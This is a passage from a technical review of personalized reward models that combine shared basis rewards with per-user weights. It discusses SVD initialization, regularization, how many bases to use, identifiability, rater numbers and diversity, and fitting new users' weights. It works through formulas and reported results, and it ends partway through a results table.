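PReF replaces the random start with one computed from the choices. The method begins with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if the user preferred the second. For example, four users might judge three pairs as follows:

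| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Users 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes such a table as a sum of components. Each component multiplies one number per user by one number per pair, and its singular value measures its size. The largest component contributes (1, 0.5, 0.5) to every row, the average of the four users' choices. The next adds (0, 0.5, −0.5) for users 1 and 2 and subtracts the same amounts for users 3 and 4. These two components together reproduce the table exactly. The decomposition has separated the users' shared preferences from their differences without using the text of the responses.

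PReF then proceeds in four steps:

1. Compute the K largest components of the table, with an approximate method if many entries are missing.
2. Multiply both the user numbers and the pair numbers of each component by the square root of its singular value. This gives every user K starting weights and every pair K target values. In the example, users 1 and 2 start with weights (0.78, 0.59) and users 3 and 4 with (0.78, −0.59).
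3. Train the network to compute basis scores from the text, so that the basis difference of each pair matches its target values as closely as possible.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood, with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

The third step is needed because the SVD only provides values for pairs in the table, while the network can score new text. The fourth is needed because the table contains choices, not reward gaps. A 0 in the table means the user chose the second response, but a reward gap of 0 would mean the user was indifferent.

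The table for the Attributes data has no missing entries. The relabelled PRISM table has 1,500 rows and 2,262 columns, and about 3% of its entries are filled. Without the relabelling, each column would have a single entry, so the table would contain no evidence of which users agree.

Shenfeld and colleagues added the penalty because either the weights or the basis scores tended to become very large, which hurt performance. The likelihood can't prevent this, because multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing all the basis scores by ten leaves every reward unchanged. The penalty discourages large weights, but training could in principle reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and enlarging the basis scores. RBD prevents this by penalising the resulting rewards instead of the weights.

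To test both additions, Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds on the same data. They compared the full method with one version that started from random values instead of the SVD and another that had no penalty. Without the SVD, performance varied much more between seeds, especially for new users. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. PReF's training data came from simulated users, so the test doesn't show how much the SVD helps with real people's choices, which are sparser and noisier.

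### Overfitting and ridge penalties

A run can also reach a very low loss and still predict new choices badly. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe ranked 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs, while RBD ranked 72.5% and 67% correctly. The pretrained reward model, which had not learned from these data, ranked 64% of the test pairs correctly, so LoRe's training had made its predictions on the test pairs worse.

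The number of coefficients helps explain this. With eight bases on 4,096-entry embeddings, LoRe has 32,768 basis coefficients, plus 1,600 weights for 200 users. If the median of 225 pairs per user is typical, the dataset has about 45,000 pairs, of which roughly 27,000 were available for training. A model with more coefficients than training pairs can learn chance patterns that don't recur in new pairs. With a single basis, and so an eighth as many coefficients, LoRe came within 0.4 percentage points of the pretrained model, but it fell behind as the number of bases grew.

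The logistic loss makes the problem worse. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all the rewards lowers the loss further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the rewards can keep growing.

RBD limits the rewards with ridge penalties, which are penalties on squared size. Let r̄ = Σ_k w̄_k v_k be the list of embedding coefficients for the population direction, and let r_u be the corresponding list for user u's whole reward. RBD adds to the loss

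λ_pop ‖r̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖r_u − r̄‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Raising a correctly ranked pair's reward gap from 5 to 10 lowers its loss by less than 0.007. But if training does this by doubling all the rewards, the penalty becomes four times as large. Training therefore stops enlarging the rewards when the gain in fit no longer covers the cost.

Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalty strengths in 33 tuning runs, using validation data and eight bases, and kept them for every other number of bases. In their main analysis of the population direction, they used λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, so the penalty on a personal deviation is 1,000 times the penalty on a shared reward of the same size.

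The researchers varied λ_δ from 0 to 16 to check whether such a heavy penalty might suppress real differences between people. At every setting, including 0, removing the personal part after training changed accuracy by no more than the noise. RBD's advantage over LoRe on these data therefore came from a better shared reward.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ridge penalties, because RBD also allows negative weights and pools the pairs. Eldagla and colleagues also switched off an optional penalty in LoRe's released code that pulls the bases towards the pretrained reward model. They describe this as the most favourable setting for LoRe, and it matches the objective that Bose and colleagues published. But the pretrained model did better than LoRe on the test pairs, so a moderate pull towards it might have helped. The result is good evidence that training on these data needs some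 regularization, but weaker evidence that RBD's form of it is the best.

### Keeping the bases apart

Even when training is stable, several bases may end up doing the same job. VRF has a separate loss term to prevent this. As described earlier, VRF places users and bases in a common space and gives each user more weight on nearby bases. Each basis has a position in this space and a spread, which represents uncertainty. The squared distance D_ij between bases i and j combines the differences in their positions and in their spreads. The separation loss is

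Σ_(i<j) max(0, τ − D_ij),

where the margin τ is a setting. With a margin of 1, two bases at a squared distance of 0.3 add 0.7 to the loss. Bases that are at least the margin apart add nothing, so the term doesn't push them further.

If two bases had the same position and spread, each user would give both the same weight w. Together they would contribute wφ_i + wφ_j = w(φ_i + φ_j) to the reward, the same as a single basis φ_i + φ_j, so the model would in effect have one fewer basis. The separation loss prevents this, but it doesn't act on the reward functions themselves, so two bases can be far apart in the common space and still rank most responses the same way.

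Lee and colleagues measured the effect by training VRF without the term:

| Dataset | Accuracy with separation loss | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 95.3% | 91.7% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| PRISM | 61.8% | 58.2% |

On PRISM, VRF without the separation term did worse than the ordinary reward model in the same study, which reached 60.1%. But removing other parts of VRF had similar effects. When Lee and colleagues used the standard loss instead of the one that accounts for disagreement between bases, accuracy on PRISM also fell to 58.2%. VRF's components seem to depend on one another, so the 3.6-point drop on PRISM doesn't mean that a separation term would add 3.6 points to another method.

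PReF's base rewards start out somewhat separated because they are initialized from an SVD, whose components are uncorrelated. Nothing in PReF's later training keeps them uncorrelated.

### Whether training needs to know who chose

Joint training needs user IDs, which many preference datasets lack. A less demanding approach would be to train an ordinary reward model on everybody's choices and use a person's identity only afterwards, to fit that person's weights. Barreto and colleagues tested this with their linear baseline, the refitted ordinary reward model described earlier.

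In this test, a simulated rater liked each of the 13 text features with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise disliked it. The researchers trained the models on 60 raters' choices, and then adapted them to 500 unseen users with ten comparisons each:

| Model | Numbers fitted per new user | Accuracy for unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, not adapted | 0 | 62.6% |
| Ordinary reward model with refitted final layer | 1,024 | 62.9% |
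| RFM with 32 bases | 32 | 70.5% |

The 99% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either side, so refitting made no detectable difference, while RFM's advantage is clear.

Features learned without user IDs may fall short because training an ordinary reward model doesn't require it to separate the 13 features. On average, these raters have a weight of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on each feature, so the model only has to learn one total in which all the features count equally. RFM has to predict the preferences of raters who like length but dislike adverbs, as well as raters with the opposite tastes, and can only do so if it represents the two features separately.

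However, as noted earlier, the refitted layer had a whole layer of weights to learn from only ten comparisons, and those weights may also have changed too little. Adaptation started from the trained reward model and used a small learning rate, with about 384 example presentations per user. A layer that had hardly changed would also nearly tie with the unadapted model. RFM was adapted under the same settings, but it had different features and far fewer weights.

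Barreto and colleagues also tested RFM with 50 comparisons per new user. Existing reward models served as the users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each was the unseen user in turn, while the others supplied the training choices. RFM matched or significantly beat both the unadapted and the refitted model in most cases. This makes it less likely that RFM's advantage depends on having only ten comparisons, but 50 are still few for fitting a layer of 1,024 numbers. A cleaner test would train RFM once with the real IDs and once with shuffled ones, and fit 32 weights per new user in both cases.

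Yoonho Lee, Jonathan Williams and colleagues proposed HyRe in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024). HyRe also trains without user IDs but keeps the number of personal weights small. It uses an ensemble built as a single network with many output heads, which each make their own prediction and all learn from the same pooled data. For a new user, HyRe gives more weight to the heads that best predict a few of that user's choices.

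This can work where the pooled data don't determine the answer, because different heads then give different answers. It is less promising where the pooled data clearly favour one answer but people disagree. If 70% of people prefer short answers, every well-fitted head will tend to score short answers higher, and no average of the heads will suit the other 30%. Joint training with IDs can learn a basis for length and give the two groups different weights on it. Barreto and colleagues did not include HyRe in their experiments, so how much this matters in practice remains an open question.

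### How many bases to learn

The methods also disagree about how many bases to use:

| Method and data | Who made the choices | Where the gains stop |
|---|---|---|
| RBD on Community Alignment | 200 real annotators | 1 |
| RBD on its own simulated users | 60 users with likes and dislikes among ten concepts | 4 |
| PReF on relabelled PRISM | GPT-4o in the role of participants | About 6 |
| VRF on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR | Mixtures of ten reward models; 40 workers | 8 |
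| VRF on PRISM | 1,246 real participants | 12 |
| RFM on UltraFeedback | Raters with 13 independent likes or dislikes | About 32 |

Part of the disagreement reflects how the users vary. RFM's raters like or dislike each of the 13 features independently, so no small set of directions captures most of the differences between them. The concepts behind RBD's simulated users overlap much more. Eldagla and colleagues drew these concepts from a set of 12 whose embedding directions had an effective rank of 5.2, meaning that they varied about as much as five independent directions would. It is therefore unsurprising that four bases were enough.

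In principle, 13 bases with signed weights could represent RFM's raters exactly. Barreto and colleagues do not explain why the model needed about 32. One possibility is that the network learns some features only approximately, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt, and needs several imperfect bases to replace one exact basis.

The best number of bases also depends on how many comparisons each new user supplies. Every extra basis adds a weight to estimate from those comparisons, so PReF might have gained from more than six bases if each user had supplied more than 40. Regularization affects how much extra bases reduce accuracy. On Community Alignment, LoRe became less accurate as the number of bases grew, while RBD was about as accurate with one basis as with 20. RBD's penalties apply to the rewards, so their strength doesn't depend on the number of bases.

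The results on real people conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 bases, and 12 worked best on PRISM, but they didn't test a single basis, so their result doesn't show that 12 are better than one. More bases can also improve the part of the reward that all users share, especially when training changes the whole language model. On Community Alignment, the personal part of RBD's reward added nothing, and a shared reward that is linear in the embedding needs only one basis.

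Shenfeld and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bases from the singular values of the table of choices. A few large values usually stand out from a long tail of small ones, and components beyond the bend between them, called the elbow, add little. On the relabelled PRISM data, the elbow was close to six, the number of bases at which accuracy levelled off. This method avoids training a separate model for each candidate number, but it requires many people to have judged the same pairs. The elbow also depends on the amount of data, because weak but real differences between people can be distinguished from noise only when the table is large enough.

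Without such overlap, developers can compare different numbers of bases on held-out choices from unseen users, adapting to each user with as many comparisons as a new user would realistically supply. They should also test a single basis with the same weight for everyone, since additional bases are useful only if the personal model outperforms this shared one.

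## What the comparisons can determine, and how many people are needed

Different sets of basis rewards, each with its own user weights, can predict exactly the same choices, so no amount of comparison data can show which set is right. How much the data determine about the rest of the model depends on who supplied the comparisons as well as how many there are.

### Different bases, same predictions

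Let φ be the list of a response's K basis scores, and let R be any invertible K × K matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. If we replace the scores φ by Rφ and each user's weights w_u by (R⁻¹)ᵀw_u, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, then

((R⁻¹)ᵀw_u) · (Rφ) = w_uᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w_u · φ.

Every reward stays the same, and so does every predicted probability.

In the earlier example, the first basis scores concision and the second scores warmth. If R has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new first basis is the sum of the two old ones, and the new second basis is concision minus warmth. The three responses, which scored (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), now score (4, 2), (3, −1) and (3, −3).

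| | Old weights | New weights | Rewards of the three responses, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 3.5, 2.0, 1.5 |
| User B | (0.2, 1) | (0.6, −0.4) | 1.6, 2.2, 3.0 |

For instance, B's reward for the first response was 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1.6 and is now 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. One of B's weights is now negative, although B's tastes have not changed. The size and sign of a weight therefore have meaning only relative to a particular set of bases. Distances between users' weights also depend on the bases, because stretching one basis and shrinking everyone's weight on it can change which users look alike. It is safer to compare users by how often their rewards rank pairs of responses the same way.

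With enough suitable data, the comparisons determine each user's total reward, up to a constant for each prompt. They also determine the space that the bases span, which is the set of all rewards that some list of weights can produce, but they do not determine the individual bases. Eldagla and colleagues therefore analyse only the population direction and each user's total reward, which are the same for every choice of R. Because the comparisons leave the individual bases open, researchers can also rotate them into a more readable form.

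### How far penalties and the simplex constraint help

The matrix R has K² free entries, or 36 for six bases. PReF's penalty on the user weights doesn't fix even the scale of the bases. A penalty on the squared size of both weights and basis scores would fix the scale but still allow any rotation, because rotating a list of numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares. In six dimensions, a rotation has 15 free parameters. RBD's penalties don't narrow the choice of bases, because they apply to the rewards, which are identical for all equivalent sets of bases.

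The simplex constraint rules out more, since the new weights must also be non-negative and sum to one. Eldagla and colleagues describe the ambiguity as a cost of dropping this constraint, but keeping it doesn't single out one set of bases either. With two bases, each user's reward is wφ_1 + (1 − w)φ_2, a point on the line between them. Suppose that every user's w lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The following bases then all fit equally well:

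| First basis | Second basis | Weight on first basis if w = 0.3 | Weight on first basis if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_1 | φ_2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7φ_1 + 0.3φ_2 | 0.3φ_1 + 0.7φ_2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5φ_1 − 0.5φ_2 | −0.5φ_1 + 1.5φ_2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The same person puts 30%, 0% or 40% of their weight on the first basis, depending on the row. The bases can move apart without limit, but closer together only until they reach the most extreme users.

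### More people or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues analysed how the number of people affects learning. Suppose researchers draw m raters at random from a population and collect n comparisons from each. For any model chosen in advance, let L be its average loss over the whole population and L̂ its average loss on the collected comparisons. The loss is the usual logistic one, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

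|L − L̂| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies across a rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between measures how much the raters' average losses differ.

The bound takes this form because each rater's average loss is one independent observation, with variance V_within/n + V_between. Asking a rater more questions makes that rater's average more precise, but it reveals nothing about people whom nobody asked. Averaging over m raters divides the variance by m:

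variance of L̂ = V_within/(mn) + V_between/m.

If n grows while m stays fixed, only the first term goes to zero. If m grows, both terms go to zero, even with one comparison per rater, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Now fix the total number of comparisons at k = mn. Substituting m = k/n gives

variance of L̂ = V_within/k + n × V_between/k.

The first term doesn't depend on how researchers split the budget. The second is proportional to n, so the variance is lowest when every rater supplies a single comparison. The following values of the bound assume a budget of 10,000 comparisons, V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

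| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, even an unlimited number of comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.0426 to 0.0421.

V_between depends on both the model and the people. A shared reward that suits the majority has a low loss for most raters and a high loss for the rest. A personal model that predicts both groups about equally well has a smaller V_between, so its training loss can be more reliable with the same number of raters.

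A second theorem covers the model that training selects, which is harder to analyze because the selection depends on the data. The bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class. For general models, the paper estimates that this logarithm is proportional to the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, which is astronomically large for free text. The theory is therefore a good guide for dividing a budget, but not for deciding how many raters to recruit.

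### The experiment with simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues then trained RFM on 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 raters in their simulation with 13 text features, and adapted it to 500 unseen users. With more raters, accuracy rose for the unseen users but tended to fall for the training raters, because the same bases had to fit more people.

The result agrees with the theory but doesn't test its recommendation for a fixed total number of comparisons. The researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so each rater supplied about the same number of comparisons and the runs with more raters had more data. Each rater also supplied far more comparisons than a real person would. In the standard setting, 60 raters made 192,000 choices, or about 3,200 each.

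The team also varied how much the raters agreed by changing the probability p that a rater likes any given feature. Two raters disagree about a feature with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. Both RFM and the ordinary reward model did better when raters agreed more, but disagreement barely affected RFM once it had 32 or more bases, while the ordinary model was much more sensitive. At p = 0.5 the average rater is indifferent to every feature, so a shared reward has almost nothing to learn.

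In another test, p stayed at 0.65 for the unseen users but varied for the training raters. The mismatch reduced both models' accuracy, but the ordinary model's fell much more, especially as the raters' p approached 0.5. An unrepresentative group of raters may therefore be less of a problem for a personal model, provided their tastes cover the features that new users care about.

### Enough comparisons to fit each rater

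The advice to collect one comparison per rater conflicts with joint training, which has to fit K weights per rater. Suppose a rater has made a single choice, and let Δφ be the chosen response's basis rewards minus the rejected one's. If the weights can have either sign, setting w = cΔφ gives a reward gap of c‖Δφ‖². For any bases that distinguish the two responses, a large c then brings the loss close to zero. All such bases fit the choice almost perfectly, so it provides no evidence about which are better.

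Likewise, for up to K comparisons, some list of weights reproduces all the rater's choices, as long as no basis difference is a weighted sum of the others. The choices can be incompatible with the bases only from comparison K + 1 onwards. A penalty on the weights, or an assumption about how weights are distributed across the population, makes it possible to learn from fewer comparisons. For example, two comparisons from each of many raters can show which preferences tend to go together. But if each person makes only one comparison and never returns, researchers can't tell a divided population from an indifferent one.

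The theory avoids this problem in two ways. First, the same rater can be drawn repeatedly, so a million single draws from the simulation's 8,192 possible raters would yield about 122 comparisons from each. Real populations are too large for such repeats. Second, to cover unseen users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting a user's weights as part of the model. The fitting uses a separate small sample of comparisons from each user, which doesn't count towards n.

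This favours recruiting many people but asking each for well over K comparisons. Lee and colleagues' best model on PRISM had 12 bases, and the median PRISM participant gave only 19 comparisons. The median in Community Alignment is 67, which leaves a wider margin.

### Why the raters must differ

A large number of raters is not enough if their tastes all vary in the same way. The weights of users A and C from the earlier examples, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), are in the same ratio, so their choices determine only the combination φ_1 + 0.5φ_2. Adding user B, with weights (0.2, 1), makes it possible to separate the two bases' contributions. In general, determining a K-dimensional space takes at least K users whose weights are linearly independent. Twenty raters can determine at most 20 dimensions, even if the model has 32 bases.

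The matrix G is the average of w_u w_uᵀ over all users. It has full rank exactly when the users' weights span all K dimensions.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, relates user diversity to how quickly a model learns to pick each user's favourite response. The paper uses the same weighted sum and a fixed, finite set of users. It measures regret, which is the true reward of a user's best response minus that of the response the fitted model ranks first. The results assume that:

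- the possible parameters form a closed and bounded set that includes the true ones, and rewards depend on them continuously;
- for each user and prompt, the best response beats every other by at least a fixed margin.

The diversity condition requires that any mistake in the bases that leads to a wrong recommendation also noticeably changes at least one user's reward. Consider alternative bases that would give some users the wrong response, but whose user weights are almost the same as the true ones. Let g be the alternative basis scores minus the true ones. Then gᵀGg is the average over users of (w_u · g)², the squared error that the mistake causes in their rewards. The condition requires the average of gᵀGg over prompts and responses to stay above some positive number for all such alternatives, however close their weights are to the true ones. A full-rank G guarantees this.

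Kang bounds the regret in two settings. In the online setting, a "greedy" learner refits the model after every choice and favours responses with high fitted rewards, without deliberately exploring. If the diversity condition holds, its total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has a worst-case total regret that grows at least in proportion to log T over T rounds. In the offline setting, the learner has n recorded choices between responses from a fixed language model, and its expected regret is at most Ce^(−cn) for constants C and c. The number of comparisons needed to reach a regret of ε therefore grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and each tenfold reduction takes another 2.3/c comparisons.

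These rates are fast because the assumptions leave only finitely many ways to assign top responses to users and prompts. Regret is therefore either zero or above a fixed threshold, and the probability of choosing a wrong assignment falls exponentially. But c can be very small, so the theorem doesn't imply that a few comparisons are enough. The margin is also a strong assumption for text, where two responses may differ by only a comma. Kang defends it by suggesting that models should treat imperceptible differences as ties.

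The claim that diversity is necessary is weaker than it looks. The offline theorem doesn't assume diversity. Its proof uses only the two assumptions above to show that any model with positive regret predicts choices worse by at least a fixed amount. Elsewhere, the paper proves that this gap in prediction is equivalent to the diversity condition. If both proofs are correct, the paper's assumptions already imply diversity.

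If nobody in a population puts any weight on warmth, for example, G has a row of zeros, and the warmth basis could be any function without changing a single prediction. Everyone still receives their favourite response, because none of them cares about warmth. The undetermined basis matters only when a new user does care, and the paper's regret counts only the original users. For new users, the training users' weights must span every direction that the new users' tastes involve. Kang points to the same idea in the theory of transfer learning, where training tasks must cover the directions needed for later ones.

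The problem is less serious if everybody gives warmth the same non-zero weight. Take two users whose weights on concision and warmth are (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5). Their rewards differ by 0.8φ_1, which isolates concision, and subtracting the concision term from either reward leaves warmth. But this works for only one quality that everybody weights equally. If everybody also gives accuracy a weight of 1, the data determine only the sum 0.5 × warmth + 1 × accuracy. The model then can't represent a new user who wants accurate but cold replies.

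In Kang's main simulation, ten users with ten bases chose between responses for 400,000 rounds, in three runs with different sampling settings. Total regret reached 37,805 to 41,351 in the first half of the rounds and grew by at most 272 in the second. This matches the predicted plateau, but all the simulated populations were diverse, so the simulations don't show what happens without diversity.

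### Counting unknowns

For a fixed catalogue, the size of the matrix gives a rough idea of how many comparisons are needed. A rank-K matrix with N users and M responses has K(N + M) numbers in its two factors. The choice of R accounts for K² of these, which leaves K(N + M − K) unknowns. With 1,000 users, 10,000 responses and five bases, there are 54,975 unknowns, or about 55 per user. With 10,000 users, there are 99,975, but only about ten per user, because more people's comparisons help estimate the responses' scores. These counts are only a guide, since each comparison gives at most one bit of information.

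The 2015 guarantee from Park and colleagues, described earlier, has a similar form, with on the order of K(log M)² comparisons per user. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 items multiplies this number by about 1.8, whereas it would grow more than tenfold if each user were modelled separately. The guarantee describes how the requirement grows, so it can't give the exact number of comparisons for a particular dataset.

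Language models have no fixed M. If the bases are linear functions of a 4,096-entry embedding, as in LoRe, 4,096 replaces M in the count. Five bases and 1,000 users then give 25,455 unknowns, or about 25 per user. The number per user approaches K as the number of users grows.

### Whether people must judge the same responses

Shenfeld and colleagues, whose PReF method starts from a table of users and pairs, call the learning problem ill-posed unless several people judge the same pair. This is true if every pair has its own K unknown values. By the same reasoning as for raters, if up to K people with linearly independent weights judge a pair, some set of values for that pair reproduces all their choices, so those choices provide no evidence about their weights.

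But when a network computes the bases from text, the same parameters determine the scores of all pairs, so one person's choices can help fit the model to another person who judged different but similar responses. In RFM's standard simulation, each pair received only about three choices from randomly selected raters, far fewer than the model's 32 bases, and the model still learned useful bases. Eldagla and colleagues also recovered a strong artificial preference signal they had added to PRISM's embeddings, although PRISM has no overlap. So overlap is not strictly necessary, at least for strong or simple differences.

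Having people judge the same pairs of replies helps separate their tastes from their topics. If one PRISM participant asks about grief and prefers a religious reply, while another asks about tax and prefers a short one, they may have different tastes, or everyone may want religious comfort in grief and brevity about tax. A model can distinguish these explanations only by extrapolating from other prompts. If both people had judged both pairs of replies, their choices would show directly whether they disagree.

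Shenfeld and colleagues created overlap in PRISM by following the protocol of PERSONA, an earlier project that used language models to judge responses in the role of particular people. This gave them 50 simulated choices for each pair. Two participants still have only a few pairs in common on average, so the model must infer much of their similarity through other participants.

The team supports the protocol by citing a high correlation between PERSONA's simulated judgements and human preferences. But simulated judges can match people well on average and still misrepresent how people disagree with each other. A language model that relies on the same few facts in every profile may also produce more regular disagreements than real people. The finding that about six bases suffice on these data may therefore describe GPT-4o's role-play better than it describes the participants.

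Ten or more real people annotated some of the prompts in Community Alignment. When ten people judge the same two responses and split six to four, a shared reward can agree with at most six of them. Averaging the majority's share over many pairs gives the maximum accuracy of any shared reward on those pairs, without fitting a model. Personal weights could add at most the difference between that maximum and 100%. The annotators' other choices can help show whether the splits reflect stable tastes or chance.

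These shared prompts account for at least 11% of the dataset's comparisons. Researchers lose some of this overlap when they use only part of the dataset. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, reduced the computation needed for embeddings by sampling 200 annotators, which left fewer people judging each prompt. Their model can be fitted without overlap, but a study that kept every annotator of the shared prompts would have a better chance of detecting weak personal differences.

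## Estimating a new user's weights from a few comparisons

Once joint training has fixed the bases, the method only has to estimate K weights for a new user, which is a standard statistical problem. Because that user may answer only five or ten questions, the estimates depend heavily on the method's prior assumptions.

### A logistic regression with K unknowns

Suppose a new user has made n choices, and let Δφ_i be the basis difference of the i-th pair, chosen minus rejected. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate the weights in PReF by minimising

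L(w) = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−w · Δφ_i)) + (β/2)‖w‖².

The first term is the joint training loss restricted to one user, and the second is an L2 penalty of strength β. The basis differences are now known, so this is an ordinary penalised logistic regression.

Let p_i = σ(w · Δφ_i) be the probability that the model gives to the i-th choice. The gradient and the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives, are

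∇L = −Σ_i (1 − p_i) Δφ_i + βw

H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Δφ_i Δφ_iᵀ + βI,

where I is the identity matrix. The curvature of the loss in a direction v is vᵀHv = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)(v · Δφ_i)² + β‖v‖². This is positive for every v other than zero, so the loss is convex and has exactly one minimum.

Take the bases for concision and warmth again, and suppose that a new user gives four answers:

| Answer | Chosen minus rejected | The chosen response was |
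|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | much more concise and slightly colder |
| 2 | (1, 1) | more concise and warmer |
| 3 | (1, −2) | slightly more concise and much colder |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | less concise and colder |

At w = (0, 0), every p_i is 0.5. With β = 1, the gradient is

∇L = −½ × [(2, −1) + (1, 1) + (1, −2) + (−1, −1)] = (−1.5, 1.5),

and the Hessian has the rows (2.75, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2.75). Newton's method approximates the loss by a quadratic function with this gradient and Hessian, and moves to its lowest point:

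w = −H⁻¹∇L = (0.46, −0.46).

Multiplying H by (1, −1) gives (3.25, −3.25), so each weight moves by 1.5/3.25 = 0.46. After further steps, the weights settle at (0.52, −0.52). This user apparently likes concision about as much as they dislike warmth.

Answers 2 and 4 contradict each other because they favour opposite sides of the same difference. Their contributions to the sum in the gradient, ½(1, 1) and ½(−1, −1), cancel. Without them, the Newton step would still lead to (0.46, −0.46). However, the Hessian contains products of differences, so the opposite signs have no effect and both answers increase the curvature. Together they raise it from 1.25 to 2.25 along the direction (1, 1). The two answers are therefore evidence that the user is close to indifferent when concision and warmth rise together.

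The inverse of the Hessian gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Here the standard deviation for each weight is 0.61, larger than the weights, so four answers are not enough to determine their signs. PReF uses the same matrix to choose which pair to show next.

LoRe's simplex constraint gives a different result. With weights (a, 1 − a), the reward gaps for answers 1 and 3 grow with a, while those for answers 2 and 4 stay at 1 and −1. The best fit is therefore (1, 0), which puts all the weight on concision. A dislike of warmth would need a negative weight, which the constraint doesn't allow.

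### What the penalty does

Without the penalty, no weights fit the four answers best under PReF's signed form. Moving the weights further in the direction (1, −1) always makes answers 1 and 3 more probable and doesn't change the probabilities of answers 2 and 4, so the weights would grow without limit.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single basis. Suppose that the two responses in every pair are one point apart, and that the user picks the higher-scoring one in a share q of n answers. Setting the gradient to zero gives n(q − σ(w)) = βw. With β = 1, the results are:

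| Answers | Choices of the higher-scoring response | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty | Predicted probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.40 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 50 | 40 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 78% |

After one answer, the data determine only the sign of the weight, and the penalty determines its size. After five answers, the penalty still halves the weight. After fifty, it has little effect, because the loss gains a term with each answer while the penalty stays the same.

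With several bases, a single answer moves the estimated weights only along the vector of differences between the two responses' basis rewards. Answer 1 alone would give (0.47, −0.24), a multiple of (2, −1), and no information about the perpendicular direction (1, 2). *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of comparisons therefore does not by itself determine how uncertain the weights are. For example, twenty pairs that differ only in length give no information about how much the user values warmth.

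The effect of β also depends on the scale of the basis scores. If the scores double, weights half as large give the same rewards with a quarter of the penalty. Developers therefore have to retune β for each set of bases unless they penalise the rewards, as RBD does.

A more important choice is where the penalty pulls the weights. PReF's penalty pulls them towards zero. Zero weights describe a user who is indifferent between all responses, so the model can't rank anything before the user's first answer. The alternative is to replace ‖w‖² with ‖w − w̄‖², where w̄ is the population's weights. A new user then starts with the shared reward, and each answer moves their weights away from w̄.

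Suppose w̄ is (0.6, 0.75), the average of users A and B from the earlier example. With β = 1, the four answers now give weights of (0.81, −0.18) instead of (0.52, −0.52). For a new pair with basis difference (1, 1), the zero-centred model predicts 50% and the population-centred model predicts 65%. The population average alone would give 79%, and the two contradictory answers lower that only part of the way to 50%.

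In Bayesian terms, both penalties correspond to a normal prior on the weights with variance 1/β in every direction, and they differ only in where that prior is centred. Centring it on the population is the better guess if most people share some tastes, and it matters most when the user has given few answers. But it does not guarantee a gain. Eldagla and colleagues used this kind of shrinkage in RBD, and on real choices from Community Alignment, fitting a new user's deviation never beat leaving it at zero.

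### How quickly accuracy rises for simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with PAL and with Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024. VPL does not fit weights for a new user. A neural network called an encoder reads the user's answers and turns them into a list of numbers, which the reward model receives as an additional input. The test used the simulated users of the Attributes data:

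| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper describes these percentages inconsistently, as win rates against the initial model's responses in the table's caption and as AUC-ROC in the text. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalised response. AUC-ROC measures how well predicted preferences separate pairs in which the user chose the first response from those in which the user chose the second. In both cases 50% means no benefit, so the ranking of the methods is clear, but the size of the gains is uncertain.

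With five answers from a new user, PReF and VPL perform equally well to within the margin of error, which is about two percentage points. With 20 answers, PReF leads by five points. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that VPL has difficulty using many examples. A logistic regression can keep improving with more answers until the weights are as accurate as the bases allow.

RFM had a harder task, because each of its simulated raters likes or dislikes 13 text features. Barreto and colleagues fitted 32 weights to between 1 and 90 comparisons from each of 500 unseen users:

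| Comparisons per new user | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared reward model, no adaptation | 62.6% |
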